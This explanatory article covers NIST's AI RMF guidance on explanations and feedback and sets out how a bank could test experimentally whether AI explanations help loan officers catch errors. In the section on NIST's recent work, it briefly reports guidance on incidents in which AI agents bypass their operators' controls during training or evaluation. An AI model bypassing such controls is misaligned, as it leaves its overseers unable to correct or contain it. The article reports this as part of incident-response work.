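Under MEASURE 3.3, NIST's Profile suggests studying how users perceive generated content and information about its origin, and how they might act on it. It also suggests collecting structured feedback on the content's quality and possible bias, and checking whether people know they can give feedback. The Profile's additions under this item don't mention appeals.

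NIST doesn't discuss citations under either item. Its suggestion to review and verify the sources in a system's output is under MEASURE 2.5, which covers validity and reliability. That placement makes sense, because a citation is evidence about whether an answer is right, not a description of how the model produced it. But the suggestion is addressed to the organisation and doesn't cover users who want to check a citation themselves.

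### Is NIST changing these items?

In July 2026, the Playbook's pages carried a notice that NIST was updating AI RMF 1.0 and would update the Playbook afterwards. NIST does not appear to have published a draft or final revision by early November 2026, so the 2023 wording of both items is still current.

The known instructions for revising NIST's framework don't appear to affect MEASURE 2.9 or 3.3. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) now carries a note about the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. MEASURE 2.9 and 3.3 mention none of these. GOVERN 3, on workforce diversity and inclusion, is much more likely to change. NIST could still make wider changes, and has said it will record every change to the framework in a version control table.

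Organisations may struggle to carry out the monitoring in MANAGE 4.1. The NIST report *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes practitioners who repeatedly asked for guidance on how to do it. Its abstract calls best practices and validated methods "nascent".

NIST's other recent work focuses on more dramatic failures. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or evaluation. NIST is also considering guidance on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions that cause harm, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. That guidance might eventually cover a faulty loan system, but it would not replace an individual applicant's appeal.

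Federal agencies have also changed their vocabulary, which matters to anyone looking for the revised framework. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directs them to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and that agencies need not revise older documents.

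According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, that definition includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. An ordinary loan-scoring model therefore counts as "super intelligence" in new federal documents, although AI researchers normally use the word for systems far more capable than any human. NIST renamed its AI topic page *Super intelligence* within a day of the order, but the page still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. The revised framework could appear under either term.

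## How can an organisation find out whether its explanations help?

A bank could follow every suggestion NIST makes about explanations and still not know whether the explanations improve its loan officers' decisions. The direct way to find out is an experiment in which some officers see the explanations and others don't. The officers would judge past applications for which the bank already knows whether the borrower repaid.

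### A step-by-step test

1. Write down the decision and what each kind of mistake costs. Approving someone who defaults usually costs a bank more than refusing someone who would have repaid.
2. Collect past cases with known outcomes that the model did not see in training, in roughly the mix that officers meet at work.
3. Run the model on all of them, save its answers, confidence scores and explanations, and count its errors. This gives the accuracy of the AI alone.
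4. Divide the officers at random into four groups. One works without AI, one sees the AI's answer, one sees the answer and confidence score, and one sees the answer, score and explanation.
5. Give everyone the time limits and options they have at work, such as referring a case to a senior colleague.
6. Record each decision and how long it took.
7. Calculate each group's accuracy, the share of the AI's errors it caught, the share of right advice it rejected and its average time per case.

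The bank should decide how it will analyse the results before it sees them. Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Answer only, against person alone | The effect of the AI's advice |
| Answer and confidence, against answer only | The effect of the confidence score |
| Answer, confidence and explanation, against answer and confidence | What the explanation adds to the score |
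| Any AI-assisted group, against the better of person alone and AI alone | Complementary performance |

Leaving out a comparison group can make a study's result impossible to interpret. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, describe a study in which five anaesthetists had to spot patients at risk of low blood oxygen. The doctors did better with an AI that explained its predictions than on their own. But nobody tested how they did with the predictions alone, so the improvement may have come entirely from the predictions.

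A further group that sees meaningless explanations is useful if the bank can afford it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which some participants saw the model's verdict with randomly highlighted words. Compared with the verdict alone, random highlighting raised accuracy by 7 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 10) and real highlighting raised it by 10 (7 to 13), so the intervals overlap. Both kinds may have helped mainly by making people follow an AI that was much more accurate than they were.

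An organisation that records only accuracy can also miss harm caused by explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from a language model made people follow an AI's predictions more often. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. People also took much longer over the most strongly persuasive explanations.

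For past loans, the bank knows whether approved applicants repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. A test on approved loans therefore gives little evidence about applicants unlike those the bank has accepted before.

A live trial has more realistic stakes and time pressure. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) presents a method for randomising which real cases come with an AI recommendation, while people still make every decision. The researchers show how to use the resulting data to compare the person alone, the person with AI and the AI alone, and they apply the method to their own trial of a pretrial risk score. A bank could randomise explanations in the same way, although officers might apply what they learned from one explanation to cases without any.

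### How many AI errors does the test need?

An explanation can only help someone catch an error if there is an error to catch, so the number of wrong recommendations matters more than the total number of cases. Suppose officers catch a share *p₁* of the AI's errors without the explanation and *p₂* with it. The number of decisions about wrong recommendations that each group needs is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

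The figure 7.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The total number of decisions is *n* divided by the AI's error rate:

| Errors caught, without and with the explanation | Decisions about wrong advice, per group | All decisions per group, AI 80% right | All decisions per group, AI 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 70% | 21 | 105 | 420 |
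| 30% and 50% | 91 | 455 | 1,820 |
| 30% and 40% | 353 | 1,765 | 7,060 |

These numbers are minimums because they are calculated as if every decision were independent, but a careful officer catches more errors than a careless one throughout the test. If each officer judges *m* wrong recommendations and the correlation between one officer's results is *r*, the bank should multiply *n* by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 10 wrong recommendations per officer and a correlation of 0.1, the 91 decisions in the middle row become about 173, so each group needs 18 officers instead of 10.

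The errors should also be varied. If 18 officers all judge the same 10 mistakes, the result may depend on a few unusual cases. This could have happened in Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, where the AI made only four mistakes. If someone catches 30% of 40 different errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 16% to 44%. With 100 errors, it narrows to about 21% to 39%. A hundred different errors is a reasonable target, but collecting that many from a model that is 95% accurate takes about 2,000 cases.

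The bank can save time by including extra errors and then weighting the results by the model's normal accuracy, *a*. For a yes/no decision:

expected accuracy = a × share of right advice accepted + (1 − a) × share of errors caught

This works only if people behave as they would at the normal error rate. Officers who notice that the AI is wrong half the time will probably check more than they would at work.

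### A test with professional fraud analysts

Amarasinghe and colleagues show how much the choice of cases and measures can matter. They repeated an earlier experiment with the same three professional analysts, who decide whether an online retailer should accept card payments. The AI was the retailer's existing random forest, which automatically approved low-risk payments and rejected the riskiest, so the analysts saw mainly the uncertain cases in between. A test on all payments would have included many easy cases that analysts don't normally review.

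In the earlier experiment, half the payments were fraudulent, and the researchers reported that explanations improved simple accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real fraud rate of 15%, let analysts refer cases to a senior colleague, and gathered 500 decisions for each version of the screen. The versions included the data alone, the model's score, three types of feature-importance explanation, and random and irrelevant explanations.

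They also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost money:

percent dollar regret = 1 − (realised revenue ÷ possible revenue)

A mistake on a $500 order counts for more than one on a $20 order. If a fraudulent order goes through, the seller loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may face more fraud later. If an honest customer is blocked, the seller may lose the sale and that customer's future business, although some customers pay another way.

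On this measure, the researchers found no evidence that the explanations helped. The experiment can't show which change caused the different result, and three analysts are too few to represent the profession. But a company that had relied on the earlier test might have paid for explanations that didn't increase its revenue.

### Why can't the bank just ask its officers?

Surveys are cheaper than experiments. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether ratings of trust and preference predict how well people decide. They used pictures of meals and a simulated AI that was 75% accurate at judging whether a meal's fat content was above a given percentage.

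One kind of explanation showed four meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. Researchers call this a proxy task because it stands in for the decision people would really make. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw both the AI's answers and its explanations.

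| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, when predicting the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust, when making the decision (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Right decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People trusted the similar meals more in the proxy task but the ingredient lists more when they made the decision. Most of those making the decision (63%) also preferred the ingredient lists, but when the AI was wrong, they were right much less often with the lists than with the similar meals. A company that chose its explanation by surveying them would have picked the lists, and more of the AI's errors would have gone uncorrected.

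The company would not have noticed the problem from overall accuracy either. The figures in the table, weighted by the AI's 75% accuracy, come to about 74% with similar meals and 73% with ingredient lists. Ratings were not always misleading, though. People with explanations trusted the AI more than people who saw only its answers, and they also made the right decision more often (74% compared with 68%).

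Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a proxy task forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can ignore it. Watching users can have a similar effect. When the researchers asked 11 more people to make the decisions while thinking aloud, these people's preferences matched those from the proxy task. Talking through the explanations probably made them pay more attention. A bank that tests its software by watching a few officers think aloud may therefore overestimate how carefully the rest will read the explanations.

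Asking people how confident they are works no better. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.8 out of 7 when the AI's advice was right and 5.7 when it was wrong. The difference was statistically significant but far too small to help a manager choose which decisions to review.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases?

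If officers make poor decisions with the AI, the bank needs to know why. Guo, Wu and colleagues compare people's decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker, who has the same information and uses it as well as possible to choose between the person's original answer and the AI's.

Take 200 loan applications, with assumed numbers. Officers first decide alone, then see the AI's answers. The two agree on 140 applications and are both right on 120 of them. They disagree on the other 60:

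| Applicants | Disagreements | AI right | Officer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Self-employed | 20 | 4 | 16 |

The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on salaried applicants and the officer on self-employed ones. Suppose the real officers follow the AI in three-quarters of disagreements, whatever the applicant's job:

| Decision-maker | Times they follow the AI (of 60) | Right decisions (of 200) |
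|---|---|---|
| Always keeps the officer's answer | 0 | 140 |
| Always follows the AI | 60 | 160 |
| Ideal | 40 | 172 |
| Ideal, but has to follow the AI 45 times | 45 | 169 |
| Real officers | 45 | 155 |

The officers make 17 fewer right decisions than the ideal. Only three of these are due to following the AI too often, which Guo, Wu and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 14 are due to following it on the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.

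The distinction affects what the bank should do. A general warning to trust the AI less might persuade officers to follow it 40 times, the ideal number. But if they still ignored the applicant's job, they would average only about 153 right decisions, two fewer than before. They would do better with a note that the AI is unreliable for self-employed applicants.

Guo, Wu and colleagues found this pattern in Bansal and colleagues' LSAT data. People relied on the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this accounted for very little of their loss. Most of it came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, even the ideal decision-maker did only slightly better than the AI alone, so participants had almost no chance of complementary performance.

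The method requires people to give their own answer before they see the AI's, and this can change how they use the advice. The ideal is also difficult to calculate for long documents or images. If every case is unique, a computer can match each one to its known outcome and make the ideal look perfect. Guo, Wu and colleagues check for this by grouping similar cases. Their method covers only choices between two answers, so it doesn't suit decisions such as setting a drug dose, where a doctor may choose something in between.

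### Working out the possible gain first

Before it runs the full experiment, the bank can identify some explanations that have little chance of helping. Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that developers should design and judge an explanation for a stated use. Developers would have to specify the possible actions, the unknown fact that determines which action is best, the payoff for each result and the information available.

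Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the paper, recommends this order of work:

1. Calculate how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with the details of each case than with the best single rule for all cases.
2. Collect people's decisions without the explanation, and calculate how much useful information in the cases those decisions leave out.
3. If both amounts are large, run the experiment and measure the explanation's effect.
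4. Compare that effect with the possible gain.

Suppose 900 of every 1,000 loan applicants would repay, so a bank that approves everyone makes 900 right decisions. If an ideal reader of the files would make only 910, the files contain little that could improve on approving everyone, and the bank should probably look for better data instead of better explanations. If an ideal reader would make 970 right decisions and the bank's officers already make 960, the explanation can add at most 10 more.

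A large improvement can also be misleading. Suppose 90% of applicants repay, and officers get 850 of 1,000 decisions right on their own and 900 with explanations. They would also have got 900 right by approving everyone, so telling them the repayment rate might have had the same effect as the explanations.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied the calculation to a doctor's decision whether to order a biopsy, using chest X-rays and patient records. They assigned a payoff of 1 to a biopsy that finds disease, 0 to one that finds nothing and 0.5 to no biopsy. Ideal use of the patient information raised the average payoff by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter, so there was room for improvement. But none of the four types of explanation they tested contained much information that was missing from the doctors' decisions, which the researchers inferred from radiology reports. To be useful, an explanation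 would have to help the doctor get more information from the X-ray itself.

They also applied it to the beer and book reviews used by Bansal and colleagues. The explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and their measured effect on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points. The calculation would have predicted this result before the experiment.

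This approach leads Guo, Ustun and Hullman to disagree with Fok and Weld and argue that an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't let anyone verify the answer. For example, it might signal that the model is unreliable and so prompt people to use their own knowledge. This is possible, as the radiologist who notices a highlighted scanner artefact shows. But Fok and Weld claim only that such explanations rarely produce complementary performance, and showing that a benefit is possible doesn't show that it is common. It would be sensible for a bank to test an explanation that officers can't check, rather than rule it out or assume that it works.

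### What would NIST's suggested measures miss?

An explanation can be faithful and well liked without helping anyone catch an error, and it would still do well on most of the tests that NIST suggests under MEASURE 2.9. The suggested actions don't include comparing users' decisions with and without the explanation, although NIST's reading list for that item includes Buçinca and colleagues' 2020 paper.

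Feedback under MEASURE 3.3 fills only part of the gap, because people report only the problems they notice. In the 200-case example at the start, users with the persuasive explanation accepted 36 of the AI's 40 wrong answers and had no reason to report them. Some applicants might appeal, but appeals reveal only wrong refusals.

A defender of the framework could reply that the Playbook also suggests override statistics, and that a careful bank would find out how many of the overrides were justified. For the 200 cases, it would see this:

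| What users see | Overrides | Overrides where the AI was wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 32 | 12 (38%) | 28 |
| Persuasive explanation | 8 | 4 (50%) | 36 |
| Explanation they can check | 32 | 28 (88%) | 12 |

After the bank adds the persuasive explanation, officers catch 4 errors instead of 12. But overrides fall from 32 to 8 and a larger share of them are justified, so a manager might reasonably conclude that officers had become better at spotting mistakes. The manager lacks the figures in the last column, which the bank can get only by checking recommendations that officers accepted.

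A random audit would do this. For every 100 accepted recommendations of each kind, the bank would expect to find about 17 errors with the answer alone, 19 with the persuasive explanation and 7 with the one that officers can check. To identify errors in loan decisions, it would have to wait for repayments or have another officer review the file without seeing the AI's answer. Under MEASURE 2.4, NIST similarly suggests that organisations compare the system's output with the true outcomes as these become available. That would reveal the AI's errors, but the bank would also have to match them with its officers' decisions.

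NIST suggests providing a way to confirm the AI's output (MEASURE 4.2), but this prevents mistakes only if officers use it, and chatbot users seldom open references. If the bank adds links to source documents, it should record how often officers open them and how many errors they catch.

The Playbook contains most of the parts of a proper test. It suggests comparisons with human performance (MEASURE 3.1), measurements in conditions like those of real use (MEASURE 2.3) and the principles of experimental design (MEASURE 2.5). These suggestions are about the AI system as a whole, so to learn what an explanation contributes, the bank would have to combine them itself and add a group of officers who see the same answer and confidence score but no explanation.
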